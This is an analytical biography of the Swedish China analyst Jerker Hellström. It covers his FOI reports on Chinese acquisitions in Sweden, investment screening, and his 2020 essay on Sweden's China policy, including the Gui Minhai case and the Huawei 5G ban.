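# Jerker Hellström: career and work of a Swedish China analyst

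## From Reuters in China to the Swedish Defence Research Agency

Jerker Hellström is a Swedish analyst of Chinese foreign and security policy. He reported from China for the news agency Reuters, and in 2008 he joined the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), a government institute. His early reports there covered China in Africa, China in United Nations peacekeeping, the European arms embargo on China, and what the Chinese government wanted from the Nordic countries. Technology was a small part of this work at first, but it became a larger part once Chinese purchases of Swedish companies became a political issue and Sweden had to decide whose equipment to allow in its 5G mobile networks. By June 2020 Hellström had left FOI and was director of the Swedish Center for China Studies.

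### Posts up to 2019

The fullest institutional account of Hellström's career is *Jerker Hellström*, a four-sentence biographical note that the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), an Estonian think tank, updated on 29 May 2018. According to the note, he was a Reuters correspondent in China before he joined the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) in 2008. In 2014–2015 he was deputy director in the Swedish foreign ministry's Office for Strategic Analysis. When the note was updated, he headed FOI's Asia and Middle East Programme, and ICDS described him as a specialist in East Asian security.

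*En ukoordinert kvintett?* ("An uncoordinated quintet?"), a 2016 article by Sverdrup-Thygeson and Hellström in the Norwegian journal *Internasjonal Politikk*, lists Hellström as a security policy analyst at FOI, so he was back from the ministry by then. He probably became head of the programme between that article and May 2018, though a byline is weak evidence because people do not always give their full title. He left FOI before 30 June 2020, when his essay *Solving Sweden's China Puzzle* was published. Its author note describes him as director of the Swedish Center for China Studies and a former head of the FOI programme.

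Hellström's spell at the foreign ministry is relevant to that essay because it gave him inside knowledge of the ministry he was writing about. The essay is about the Swedish government's China policy, and he interviewed people who had worked on it.

The institutional biographies give neither his education nor his languages, and a posting in China does not by itself show a command of Mandarin.

### FOI and the evidence it works from

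FOI does research for Sweden's "total defence", which combines military and civil defence. Sweden created the agency in 2001 by merging an aeronautical research institute founded in 1940 with a defence research institute founded in 1945. The defence institute's forerunners included the armed forces' chemical institute. FOI's work also includes political analysis of Asia.

An account of that branch survives from April 2010, when Hellström sent an online guide to Asian studies a link. The resulting entry, *Asia Security Studies Programme* (2010), reproduces the programme's description of itself. The programme covered East Asia, South Asia and the Persian Gulf and had eight themes: nuclear policy, the development of armed forces, defence and foreign policy, terrorism and non-state groups, regional conflicts, interference by outside powers, economics, and energy. Technology was not a separate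 theme. Some researchers worked in the programme permanently and others temporarily.

The Ministry of Defence commissions or funds at least some of FOI's research on China. The trade site Nordic Defence Sector reported that FOI had built a framework for the ministry for studying China's military capability, which would underpin the agency's coming studies of Chinese military power. The framework covers equipment, doctrine, strategic aims and organisation. Another study, described in FOI's *Viktiga aspekter av Kinas innovationskraft missas* ("Important aspects of China's innovative power are missed"), drew on money that the ministry gives the agency each year to follow emerging technologies. Western opinion had swung from seeing China as barely able to innovate to seeing it as the most innovative country in the world. In the study, Frida Edvardsson Lampinen and Anders Schröder examined why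 this view misses what innovation is in practice. Both examples illustrate how FOI works in general, but they are not evidence of who commissioned any particular report by Hellström.

FOI also publishes much of its research, so its work reaches well beyond the ministry. An FOI report on China's future was the starting point for a September 2025 meeting of Swedish research organisations specialising in China, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, which hosted the meeting.

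Published work of this kind relies on open sources, which analysts can obtain without secret intelligence, such as laws, speeches, company filings, trade statistics, newspapers and academic papers. Analysts often supplement these with interviews. Christopher Weidacher Hsiung, a researcher at FOI, told Nordic Defence Sector that sources and data on the Chinese military exist despite the country's limited openness, and that "it's not enough to count tanks". His colleague Oscar Almén said the purpose was to complement a field in which American research dominates.

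Open sources are good for establishing what happened in public. They can show who owns a company, what a law obliges it to do, which minister visited whom, and what an official chose to stress in a speech. They are much weaker on secret orders and unannounced intentions. A count of visits or purchases built from public traces also misses any that left no trace, so it is safer to read it as a minimum.

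A satellite station near Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, illustrates the limits of what an analyst can conclude from public information. China built the station in 2016, and it relays images of the Arctic. Keegan Elmer reported in the *South China Morning Post* that FOI had warned the station could be serving the Chinese military, for instance by providing extra surveillance if an enemy disabled China's military satellites in a war. Confirming that it does serve the military would require knowledge of the station's traffic or its operators' orders, neither of which is public. When Hellström mentioned the station in 2020, he likewise said only that researchers had warned that the Chinese military could use it.

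Espionage is even harder to study, because the people who do it try to leave no public trace. Chinascope's news digest *Swedish Defense Research Agency Suspects Beijing of Cyber Espionage Activities* describes an FOI report by the analyst Johan Englund that used only open sources. Englund concluded that China combines illegal cyber espionage with lawful methods such as buying companies, collaborating on research and hiring foreign experts. Hellström's later work on technology began with these lawful methods, which are the easiest to study from open sources because company purchases and joint research projects tend to leave records.

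### Africa, peacekeeping and the arms embargo, 2009–2010

The publication list in *Asia Security Studies Programme* has three reports by Hellström from his first two years or so at FOI. *China's Emerging Role in Africa – a Strategic Overview* and *Blue Berets Under the Red Flag*, on China in the UN peacekeeping system, date from 2009. *The EU Arms Embargo on China: a Swedish Perspective* followed in 2010. These are the only titles about China on the list for those years. Other people wrote the programme's earlier China reports, which date from 2004 and were about energy.

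The 2009 titles all concern what China does far from its own borders. The 2010 report turned to a European policy, the EU arms embargo on China. The European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government, declared the embargo in Madrid on 27 June 1989, weeks after the Chinese army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. The EU has never agreed on a detailed definition of "arms embargo", so each member state interprets the term under its own laws and procedures, according to the Government Offices of Sweden's *Sanctions against China*. A Swedish perspective on the embargo makes sense because what a Swedish company is forbidden to sell depends partly on Swedish law and procedures.

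### What China wanted from the Nordic countries

*China's Political Priorities in the Nordic Countries*, which FOI published in March 2014 as report number 3879, covers technology. In 2016 the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) published a four-page version by Hellström under the same title, with the subtitle "from technology to core interests".

In the report, Hellström examined what Chinese policymakers wanted from Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden between 2007 and 2013. He drew on official statements, academic papers and think-tank reports, and in the autumn of 2013 he interviewed Chinese diplomats, Nordic officials and scholars in the Nordic capitals. He concluded that China had four main aims across the region: to use the Nordic countries as a "sounding board and door opener", to obtain technology and know-how, to advance its core interests, and to improve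 its image. He assumed, however, that the region seldom came up on China's foreign policy agenda.

In their 2016 introduction to a set of studies of the five Nordic countries, Sverdrup-Thygeson and Hellström explained what several of these aims meant in practice. China saw the Nordic states as stable, predictable and fairly easy to deal with, so they were a convenient place to try out new approaches, such as free-trade talks with the countries outside the EU, before Beijing attempted something similar on a larger scale.

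China's demand for technology came from its economic reforms. The country was trying to change from the world's factory into a high-income economy based on innovation, and it needed foreign know-how to do so. Few subjects got as much attention in official Chinese statements about the region as green energy technology. Knowledge of the Arctic was an equally prominent priority, because melting ice might open new sea routes.

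"Core interests" is Beijing's term for matters on which it will not bargain. Sverdrup-Thygeson and Hellström list three: political stability under one-party rule, national sovereignty and territorial integrity, and economic and social development. The Nordic governments came into conflict with Beijing over these interests when their leaders received the Dalai Lama. Norway fared worst. After the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, Beijing began a political boycott of Norway that was still in place when the article appeared.

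The report also estimates how much effort China put into the region. Chinese embassies had from about 8 diplomatic staff in Reykjavik to about 40 in Stockholm. Sweden received around 60 official Chinese delegations a year between 2008 and 2013, and Denmark and Finland 40 to 50 each. The estimate for Norway is 30 to 40 a year and ends in October 2010, the month of the Nobel announcement. Iceland received 16 to 18 in 2012, more than a quarter of the Swedish figure, though its population is about a thirtieth of Sweden's. This fits China's interest in the Arctic and in free-trade partners outside the EU.

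Official statements are good evidence of what Beijing was willing to stress in public. But a visiting diplomat can easily praise green technology, and would be unlikely to mention an interest in technology with military uses in the same speech. Interviews with Nordic officials offer some check on this, since they had met the delegations. Delegation counts are another check, because visits take time and money, but they don't show what the visitors wanted. The finding that China wanted Nordic technology is therefore well supported, but which technology it wanted most, and for what purpose, is less certain than the emphasis on green energy suggests.

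In 2016, Sverdrup-Thygeson and Hellström saw two trends that could benefit both China and the Nordic countries. Nordic technology, brands and know-how could support China's reforms, and Chinese investment could be especially useful to the Nordic countries because they still had rather little of it. They also suggested that a more united region would be better placed to argue for a northern branch of the "new silk roads", China's programme of economic links with Europe. Their concerns were political, chiefly how small states can defend liberal values against a country that regards criticism as interference. Their article does not discuss foreign ownership of technology companies as a security problem.

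They were more doubtful about a joint Nordic policy. They saw China's interests in the region as fairly uniform but thought the Nordic governments' priorities varied. Chinese diplomats and academics had floated a "5+1" forum, in which the five countries would meet China together, and the Nordic Council, the region's body for cooperation between parliaments, had agreed to look into the idea. A forum might win the region better access in Beijing, but the EU already distrusted a similar arrangement between China and sixteen countries in central and eastern Europe, and only three of the Nordic five are EU members. The Nordic countries' policies also differed. A 2011 survey by the European Council on Foreign Relations had put Sweden and Denmark among the countries relatively critical of China's political system, and Finland in a milder group.

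Part of this picture was soon out of date. By 2020 Hellström was writing that Sweden's relations with China had seemed to be at a historic low since at least 2018, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the region is easy to deal with. The finding on technology held up better, but its significance changed. By 2019, when FOI published a study of Chinese acquisitions in Sweden to which he contributed, the Swedish debate was about the risks of letting technology go.

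### Terms in the later debate

That debate uses several specialised terms. An acquisition is the purchase of all or part of an existing company. A majority stake gives the buyer control, unlike a minority stake. Under investment screening, a government reviews foreign purchases of companies and can block them or set conditions on security grounds. Made in China 2025 is a 2015 industrial plan that names the high-technology sectors in which the Chinese state wants to lead. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian research and industry serve the armed forces, and vice versa, which is one reason the sale of a purely civilian company can worry a defence ministry. 5G is the fifth generation of mobile network technology.

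In its China communication, "Approach to matters relating to China", published on 2 October 2019, the Swedish government promised a national knowledge centre on China. This became the Swedish National China Centre, part of the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. The political scientist Björn Jerdén has directed it since 2021. It is separate from the Swedish Center for China Studies, which Hellström directed.

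## Chinese purchases of Swedish technology companies, 2016–2019

In 2019 Hellström and his FOI colleagues Oscar Almén and Johan Englund published *Kinesiska bolagsförvärv i Sverige* ("Chinese company acquisitions in Sweden"). They found that Chinese buyers had bought into about 65 Swedish companies since 2002. The buyers had taken control of 51 and held minority stakes in the other 14, according to ScandAsia's *China has major economic interests in Sweden but trade is not unproblematic*. Most of the purchases came after 2014, and 2017 was the busiest year. Hellström had apparently written on the subject in a 2016 FOI report, *China's Acquisitions in Europe*.

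### Sweden's welcome in 2017

Two years before the survey, hardly anyone in Sweden objected to Chinese investment. Nicola Nymalm and Martin Forslund of the Swedish Institute of International Affairs wrote in "Encountering open doors" that government, business, trade unions and the media almost all saw it as a source of jobs and production. Their chapter appeared in *Chinese Investment in Europe*, which Seaman, Huotari and Otero-Iglesias (2017) edited for the European Think-tank Network on China. The Chinese carmaker Geely had bought Volvo Cars in 2010 and revived it, which greatly improved the reputation of Chinese owners. Two failures, a convention centre in Kalmar and a much-delayed hotel in Älvkarleby, had little effect on this view.

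Sweden had no national system for authorising foreign investments at the time. In 2017 a Hong Kong investor bought a former navy submarine base, the port of Fårösund on the island of Gotland, and offered the navy free use of it. Swedes were warier of Russian buyers, whose possible investments drew criticism as a threat to national security.

Nymalm and Forslund found that Chinese investors came mainly for technology and established brands. Most of the investors wanted products they could introduce in China, and access to European customers mattered less. This agrees with Hellström's 2014 report on the Nordic countries. China's ambassador to Sweden, Chen Yuming, had linked investment in advanced manufacturing to Made in China 2025.

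In their chapter, Nymalm and Forslund expected no significant increase in Chinese investment in the near future, but one soon came. They put the total from 2000 to 2016 at about €1.6 billion, using data from the research firm Rhodium Group. Bohman and Nymalm's *Kinesiska investeringar i Sverige* (2020), which used Rhodium data up to 2018, gave a total of €6.5 billion. Unless Rhodium revised its older figures heavily, about three-quarters of that investment came in 2017 and 2018. Much of the increase had little to do with advanced technology. The main deals of 2017 were Dalian Wanda's purchase of the cinema company Nordic Cinema Group and Taison's purchase of the paper maker Nordic Paper.

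### How to count a Chinese purchase

Any count of Chinese purchases depends on which deals qualify and how far the researcher follows the chain of owners. Nymalm and Forslund compared two datasets that differ on both points. Rhodium adds up individual deals, including new facilities, later expansions and purchases of more than 10 percent of a company's votes, but leaves out deals under €1 million. Statistics Sweden, the national statistics agency, uses information that companies must report by law, and includes reinvested profits, loans, commercial property and long leases. For 2013–2016, Rhodium found €120 million of Chinese investment in Sweden, and Statistics Sweden found almost €1.9 billion.

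Hellström, Almén and Englund's headline figure avoids part of this problem because it counts companies, which can be included even if nobody disclosed the price. However, it counts a small workshop the same as a carmaker. A student thesis, *The potential effects of the new FDI screening mechanism on Chinese FDI*, describes the 51 takeovers as majority purchases of Swedish parent companies, which would mean that a group with twenty subsidiaries counts once.

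To trace ownership, analysts look up the registered buyer's owner, then that owner's owner, and so on until they reach a person, a state body or a company that no one else controls. In *China's Global Ownership*, Bai, Ke and colleagues (2025) did this for 161,773 companies in 159 countries, following ownership chains through tax havens. For a single country, analysts can do much of this by hand from company registers and annual reports, but they will still miss hidden owners.

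Nymalm and Forslund recorded that GAE, a company based in Hong Kong, bought the Swedish chip company Silex Microsystems in 2015. Statistics Sweden counted the purchase as Chinese. Rhodium did not, because it includes money that passes through Hong Kong only if it can trace the money to the mainland. Evertiq's *Silex Microsystems returns to Swedish ownership* (2025) names the buyer as NAV Technology, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Sai Microelectronics. An analyst who looked only at the Hong Kong company could therefore miss a mainland owner.

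Some reports of the survey did not clearly distinguish control from part-ownership. When the survey came out, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported that Chinese owners had bought some 65 Swedish companies, including Volvo and Spotify, although the Chinese technology company Tencent held less than a tenth of Spotify's shares. The foundation compared the Swedish total with the 108 Chinese mergers and acquisitions it had recorded in Canada since 2003.

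### AB Volvo and the chip companies

Geely's 2018 investment in the truck maker AB Volvo was only one of 14 Chinese minority stakes in Swedish companies, but it was the main reason the value of Chinese investment in Sweden rose that year. Geely bought 8.2 percent of the shares in AB Volvo, which has been separate from Volvo Cars since 1999. The shares carried 15.6 percent of the votes, which made Geely a major shareholder but did not give it control. The Swedish investment company Industrivärden was still the largest owner.

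The stake also affects the survey's employment figure. ScandAsia reported that the 65 companies had around 60,000 employees, 40,000 of them in western Sweden, mainly because of Geely's investments in Volvo Cars and AB Volvo. The total therefore seems to include the truck maker's Swedish workforce, although Geely does not run the company. According to official data in Nymalm and Forslund's chapter, Chinese-owned businesses in Sweden employed fewer than 20,000 people in 2015. The later figure of 60,000 is best read as the number of people working at companies with some Chinese ownership, including many whose employer was not Chinese-controlled.

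Chip companies are a much smaller part of the total, but they matter more to the argument about technology. Hellström has mentioned three semiconductor companies, and two of them are probably Silex and Norstel. Silex makes sensors and other microscopic mechanical devices on silicon for other companies. Norstel, in Norrköping, produces silicon carbide, a material for power electronics and, in one form, for radar components. An Xin Capital, a Chinese semiconductor fund, bought all of Norstel's shares, according to Nordic9's *Norstel snapped up by Chinese semiconductor investment fund An Xin*. Norstel's backers had included Fouriertransform, a Swedish state-owned investment company, so the state was presumably among the sellers.

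Press accounts of the survey do not mention artificial intelligence, either as a sector or as the business of a company on the list. Made in China 2025 has no separate heading for AI either, although it covers information technology and robotics. The survey is evidence about Chinese interest in Swedish industry generally, and it would be a stretch to treat it as early work on AI.

### Did the Chinese state direct the purchases?

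About half of the takeovers were reportedly in sectors named in Made in China 2025. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada noted that the survey linked Chinese investments to industrial policies for acquiring technology. This is a reason to examine the purchases more closely, but it does not show that Beijing ordered them.

One problem is that the Swedish share has no baseline. The plan covers ten broad sectors, including vehicles, new materials and medical devices, and Sweden has many companies in these fields. If half of all the Swedish companies foreigners buy belong to these sectors, Chinese buyers choosing at random from that group would match the plan half the time. A researcher would have to compare Chinese purchases with, say, American or German ones to detect any special interest. The Swedish share is not unusually high compared with the share in Germany, where 112 of 175 Chinese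 deals, or 64 percent, matched the plan, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Is China Systematically Buying Up Key Technologies?* (2018).

The timing is also ambiguous. The plan dates from 2015 and the survey goes back to 2002, so some purchases that match the plan, such as Volvo Cars, came before it. Purchases sped up after 2014, as one would expect if the plan had an effect, but Chinese investment was growing fast across the whole EU. It rose from €1.6 billion in 2010 to €35 billion in 2016, according to Rhodium figures that Seaman and colleagues cite in their introduction.

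Bohman and Nymalm reported, also from Rhodium data, that private companies made 72 percent of Chinese investments in Sweden between 2000 and 2018. Rhodium classes a company as state-owned if actors linked to the state own and control more than 20 percent of it, so the high private share is not the result of a loose definition. Geely is private, and a carmaker has ordinary business reasons to want a share in a truck maker.

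But private ownership does not rule out state influence. Beijing restricted outgoing investment in 2016 and 2017, which shows that it can at least stop purchases it dislikes. In Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI maps how Chinese firms could sidestep EU investment screening* (2026), Tobias Junerfält of FOI said that far from all Chinese investments come at the state's direct request, but that companies are under strong pressure to act in the Communist Party's interest. In a report on the party's role inside companies, FOI (2025) found that the party's influence was less obvious in foreign-owned companies in China than in Chinese ones.

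The case for deliberate targeting is strongest for semiconductors. According to an opinion article on the site PubAffairs Bruxelles, Chinese buyers went after the whole chip supply chain in Europe between 2015 and 2018, and Silex was one of the purchases. The pattern suggests targeting because the plan set a goal of self-sufficiency and the buyers acquired companies at several stages of production. Bai and colleagues also found that Chinese investors, especially state-owned companies, tend to choose companies that do a lot of research. This evidence doesn't show who decided on any particular Swedish deal. That would require evidence such as state loans tied to the purchase or instructions to the buyer.

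It is also unclear how much technology Sweden lost. Chinese-owned companies such as Volvo Cars spent SEK 17.6 billion on research in Sweden in 2023, according to the Swedish National China Centre's *Förslag om utgående investeringsgranskning* (2026). A company can keep its laboratories in Gothenburg while sharing the results with its owner, but the owner still has to learn to do what the company does. Edvardsson Lampinen and Schröder's FOI study of Chinese innovation is a useful corrective to a list of purchases, which measures access to technology but gives little indication of the buyer's ability to develop it.

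### Opinion hardens

The Swedish debate had changed a great deal by the time the survey appeared. Bohman and Nymalm analysed more than 50 Swedish media articles, along with official documents and think-tank reports, and found that authorities, parties, journalists and civil society had all begun to describe Chinese investment as a possible security threat during 2018 and 2019. Nymalm had described the earlier, opposite mood in the 2017 chapter she co-wrote.

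Business leaders also became more critical, though less so than others. Jacob Wallenberg, chairman of the investment company Investor, said Sweden should think through the consequences of Chinese companies buying into Swedish ones. Fredric Cho of the Sweden-China Trade Council disagreed, arguing that most Chinese companies abroad act commercially and without political involvement. Few people in the debate treated Geely's purchase of Volvo Cars as a security matter.

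A plan for a deep-water port at Lysekil, on the west coast, alarmed people more than most completed purchases did. A Chinese state-owned construction company and a Hong Kong firm were looking into the project in 2017, and press reports linked a leading figure in the Hong Kong firm to the Chinese army. The Chinese consultants behind the plan withdrew in 2018 for unknown reasons. Bohman and Nymalm pointed out that several possible explanations for the companies' interest never came up in public, and that suspicions of China could gain attention without a closer analysis of motives. Hellström, Almén and Englund's list was useful because it gave both sides cases to argue about, and Bohman and Nymalm referred readers to it.

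Buying then seems to have slowed. ScandAsia reported only around five further acquisitions after the survey. FOI returned to the subject in 2023 with *Kinesiska investeringar i Sverige* ("Chinese investments in Sweden"), and the Swedish Institute of International Affairs reprinted a table from it in *Sverige och Kina i återblick* (2023). The FOI report's title refers to investments in general, not only acquisitions, so a larger total there would not by itself mean that takeovers had picked up again. Kauppila and Cappelin's *The China dilemma in foreign direct investment screening* (2023) ranks Sweden as the sixth-largest destination in the EU for Chinese direct investment over 2000–2022, just behind Finland.

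### The screening law

The Swedish government was sceptical when the European Commission proposed a common framework for investment screening in September 2017. It wanted a fuller analysis of the consequences and worried about unjustified barriers to trade, but by March 2018 it supported the idea. Sweden's own screening law came into force on 1 December 2023. FOI had broadly backed an official inquiry's proposals for the law in February 2022, after Hellström had left the agency.

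The law covers companies in seven kinds of protected activity, including essential services, military equipment, products with both civilian and military uses, and emerging technologies. Anyone who plans to invest in such a company, including a Swedish investor, must notify the Inspectorate of Strategic Products (ISP). The requirement applies from 10 percent of the votes, so a stake like Geely's in AB Volvo would now require a notification if the company did protected work. ISP has 25 working days to clear the investment or open an in-depth review. A review normally takes up to three months, or six if there are special reasons. ISP can prohibit an investment only if it has a link outside the EU.

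In its *Redogörelse till regeringen* (2026), ISP reported 1,987 notifications in 2025, up from 1,261 the year before. Wholly Swedish investors made 58 percent of the 2025 notifications. By the end of 2025, ISP had opened 46 in-depth reviews, which had led to three prohibitions and six approvals with conditions. It closed another ten without a ruling, four of them after it had announced its intended decision. The number of prohibitions probably understates the law's effect, since some investors may withdraw when they expect a refusal. The published figures do not separate Chinese investors from others outside the EU.

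Sweden screens far more investments than its size would suggest. It accounted for about 42 percent of all investment reviews in the EU in 2025, and its notifications rose by 20 percent in 2026, according to *Sverige sticker ut i EU* (Johansson 2026). In *Sveriges system för investeringsgranskning*, the National Board of Trade estimates Sweden's share of EU notifications at around 60 percent. These shares are high largely because Swedish investors are required to notify. The board also cites research showing that screening reduces mergers and acquisitions in the affected sectors by 12–16 percent, which is a real loss if most of the deals prevented were harmless.

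The Swedish law also applies to new facilities, unlike most countries' laws. The Swedish National China Centre's *The Putailai investment case* (2026) recounts how Putailai, a Chinese maker of battery materials, signed an agreement in April 2023 for a plant in the Sundsvall area and dropped the project after a long Swedish review. Silex changed hands without a prohibition. In June 2025, Swedish investors agreed to buy a majority stake from its Chinese owner in a deal that valued the company at SEK 5.5 billion.

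Screening is less effective against influence that does not come from ownership. In December 2026, Nordic Defence Sector described a study in which FOI researchers warned that a Chinese company can gain influence over a European one through a side agreement or by supplying software updates that the European company depends on. The study was theoretical, so it does not show how often this happens. A survey of acquisitions would also miss such cases.

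## Work since 2020: Sweden's China policy, 5G and artificial intelligence

In his June 2020 essay, *Solving Sweden's China Puzzle*, Hellström described how Sweden's China policy had changed over two decades and what it still lacked. Most of the essay concerns diplomacy, trade and human rights. It discusses technology as a security problem, chiefly the question of who should supply Sweden's 5G networks. It does not discuss artificial intelligence, and Hellström does not appear to have published on AI elsewhere.

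### The Swedish Center for China Studies

Little is certain about the center Hellström directed when the essay came out, including who funded it, what it published and how long he ran it. It is also unclear what posts he has held since.

The government funds most of the separate Swedish National China Centre's work, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Swedish National China Centre*. A third body with a similar name, the Stockholm China Center, belongs to the Institute for Security and Development Policy (ISDP) and brings Asian delegations to Stockholm for seminars, according to ISDP's *Stockholm China Center*.

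### How Sweden came to write a China policy

The essay opens at a national security conference in January 2019, where a panellist complained that Sweden had no China strategy. Annika Söder, then state secretary for foreign affairs, called out from the audience that work on one was under way. An ambassador later told Hellström that this was unheard of, and doubted that anyone had been trying to write an official strategy. Four weeks after the conference, the government told parliament it was working on one. Hellström suggests that an apparently spontaneous remark had become policy. He may be right, but Söder was better placed than most ambassadors to know what the ministry was preparing.

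Sweden's previous policy was an "Asia strategy" from 1999, when Swedish policymakers believed that trade and other contacts would make China more liberal. China had signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and promised to ratify it. The strategy treated this promise as a new basis for cooperation. A 2002 update noted that China had not ratified the covenant, that it used the death penalty and torture and persecuted religious groups, and that the situation in Tibet and Xinjiang had worsened.

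Sweden did not publish another policy on China for 17 years. According to Hellström, after Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, policymakers only slowly accepted that the 2002 observations still held and that the Communist Party had no plans for political reform. The government had recorded those observations in its own documents long before it changed course, which suggests that a lack of information was not the main obstacle.

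Commercial interests were probably part of the reason. When Prime Minister Stefan Löfven visited China in 2015, Swedish reporters pressed him to say whether it was a dictatorship, but he would only call it a one-party state without free elections. Sweden's foreign minister had recently set off a crisis with the Arab League by calling Saudi Arabia a dictatorship, and some Swedish companies feared a repeat. On his next visit, in 2017, Löfven brought executives from more than 60 companies, and the two sides signed 18 contracts.

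### Gui Minhai and the ambassador

The dispute over Gui Minhai did most to sour Sweden's relations with China. Gui, a Swedish citizen who published lurid books in Hong Kong about the private lives of Chinese leaders, disappeared from Thailand in late 2015. He turned up in Chinese custody, where he made an apparently forced confession on state television. The authorities released him in October 2017, but seized him a few months later while he was on a train to Beijing with Swedish diplomats. In February 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to ten years in prison for "illegally providing intelligence overseas". The court said he had applied in 2018 to regain his Chinese citizenship, but Sweden still regards him as a Swedish citizen.

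China's ambassador in Stockholm, Gui Congyou, made matters worse in November 2019 by saying that Sweden's culture minister would be unwelcome in China if she presented Gui Minhai with a literary prize. Löfven, who had usually said little about China, replied that Sweden would never give in to such a threat. Three parties wanted the ambassador expelled, but Foreign Minister Ann Linde preferred to keep talking. The foreign ministry summoned him dozens of times between his arrival in 2017 and June 2020.

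Hellström concluded that appeasement had not worked. Human Rights Watch's *Sentenced Publisher Exposes Sweden’s Flawed China Strategy* (2020) went further and argued that Sweden had leverage over Beijing and should use it to get Gui Minhai released. Hellström was more doubtful, because he thought Sweden was too small to achieve much alone. Gui Minhai was still in prison in October 2025, when a Swedish foreign minister visited China for the first time in 11 years, according to The Star's *Sweden demands China free jailed bookseller* (2025). His continued imprisonment does not settle the disagreement, because Sweden never seriously tested whether it had leverage.

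Sweden's trade with China held up better than diplomatic relations. Swedish exports to China grew by 7 percent in 2019, to SEK 72 billion, and China was Sweden's eighth-largest export market. Hellström took this as a sign that the quarrel had done limited commercial damage. But total exports could rise even if Beijing punished a few companies.

### The 2019 China communication

The government's 22-page China communication covered almost every policy area, from defence to culture, and described China's development as a source of both "opportunities and challenges". For many of its harsher judgements it relied on statements by the EU and the Swedish intelligence services. The opposition Moderate Party had been blunter. Its leader, Ulf Kristersson, wrote in April 2018 that Europe had to defend its "existential values" even at a cost to trade. (Hellström's 2019 Twitter thread on a Moderate Party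 article likewise reports the party's views, not his.)

Hellström mainly criticizes the communication for not explaining how to choose between trade and human rights when the two conflict. It promised to raise human rights clearly and consistently in meetings with Chinese officials, and also called China increasingly important for Swedish jobs and growth. An official deciding whether to risk an export contract by speaking up for a prisoner would find no answer in it. Other critics complained that it lacked detail and specific actions.

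Söder gave Hellström the reasonable defence that a published strategy cannot be as explicit as an internal one. If Sweden announced how much trade it would sacrifice for human rights, Beijing would know how much pressure to apply. But outsiders cannot tell whether the government made that choice privately or avoided it.

### Was Sweden naive?

Swedish critics often accused their politicians and business leaders of naivety about China. Lars Fredén, ambassador in Beijing from 2010 to 2016, said that Sweden combined "limitless naïveté" with advanced technology that often had direct military uses. Hellström qualified this criticism, saying that it came from every side of politics and should not be aimed at one government, and that the naivety might already have disappeared.

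The share of Swedes with an unfavourable view of China rose from 40 percent in 2007 to 70 percent in 2019 and 85 percent in 2020, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited in The Diplomat's *Sweden Becomes Latest and Among Most Forceful to Ban Huawei From 5G* (2020). Hellström also found unusual agreement on China in parliament. Polls and speeches are weak evidence of how a state agency or company will act when money is at stake, but within four months of the essay the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation and the telecoms regulator had both turned away from Chinese partners.

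Hellström expected Sweden to depend on the EU when it needed to stand up to China. Because the EU often struggles to agree, he also suggested working with democracies such as Canada, Australia and Japan, and involving Taiwan. The EU left much of the choice of 5G suppliers to its members. It had drawn up common criteria for assessing them, but governments applied the criteria in very different ways.

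### 5G and the decision to exclude Huawei

The Chinese company Huawei was the main competitor of Sweden's Ericsson in mobile network equipment. The United States alleged that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment for spying. The Swedish communication did not name Huawei, but it noted that several countries had restricted certain Chinese suppliers because they had links to the Chinese authorities or were obliged to cooperate with them.

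Sweden was one of the first EU members to pass a law on screening 5G suppliers. In February 2020 the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS) said there would be no outright ban on Huawei, but every supplier would face a stricter security review. Chinese state media celebrated the announcement. Hellström pointed out that the armed forces and the Security Service still had to assess the suppliers, so agencies rather than politicians would decide, partly on classified information.

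The Swedish Security Service (Säkerhetspolisen) wrote in its yearbook for 2019 that China used advanced cyber espionage to develop its economy and armed forces, including by stealing technology and research. This was a reason for caution about Chinese suppliers, though it is not evidence that Huawei's equipment had been used to spy on Sweden.

Rühlig and Björk (2020), of the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, did not trust China or its technology companies, but they were sceptical of excluding Huawei from Europe's networks. They thought a ban was not the most effective way to deal with the future risks of 5G and technological dependence. Hellström's essay describes the security concerns without arguing for or against a ban.

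Hellström predicted that officials might not always mention China explicitly in decisions on 5G and investment screening. Security rules tend to apply to all countries, and many Swedes feared that Beijing would retaliate through trade.

On 20 October 2020 PTS barred the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE from Sweden's 5G networks and gave operators until January 2025 to remove their equipment. It cited advice from the armed forces and the Security Service, which called China one of the biggest threats to Sweden. Tim Rühlig said Sweden could have banned Huawei "in silence", as Italy had done by making high-risk suppliers too costly to use, according to ABS-CBN News' *In banning Huawei and ZTE, Sweden calls China a national security threat*. Britain had also ordered Huawei's removal, with a deadline of 2027. In Germany, critics accused Chancellor Angela Merkel of delaying a law that could restrict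 the company.

Hellström's prediction was therefore wrong about 5G, one of the two cases he had chosen. It held up better on investment screening, since Sweden's later law does not single out China. His "not always" allowed for exceptions, but the 5G decision was a large one. The general rules on suppliers were neutral between countries, but the agencies were blunt about China when they applied them. Perhaps they had less reason than a trade minister to protect exports. The Diplomat suggested another explanation, that the long dispute over Gui Minhai had made Sweden readier to treat China as a threat.

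Hellström was right that retaliation was a realistic fear. In January 2021 China's commerce ministry urged Sweden to correct its "mistake" and threatened to take "all necessary measures", according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese ministry of commerce threatens Sweden over Huawei ban*. Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, had reportedly texted Sweden's trade minister, Anna Hallberg, asking her to intervene on behalf of Huawei, his company's competitor. Caixin Global's *Did Ericsson CEO Seek to Influence Sweden's Decision Over Huawei Ban* (2021) reported that Hallberg said she had not contacted PTS.

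Ericsson lost half its market share in China in the year after the ban, according to DIIS's *After China*, a summary of an article by Luke Patey. Ericsson was the company most exposed to the ban's consequences, but it could bear the loss because China had not provided more than a tenth of its revenue since 2001 and it had gained contracts in other countries that excluded Huawei.

### The Kiruna satellite station

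Hellström's essay only lists the Chinese satellite station near Kiruna among several controversial projects. FOI's warning about the station came from John Rydqvist, who told Swedish television in January 2019 that the arrangement was inappropriate because China's space programme was largely military and its civilian and military parts were hard to separate (SVT, *Försvarsexpert*).

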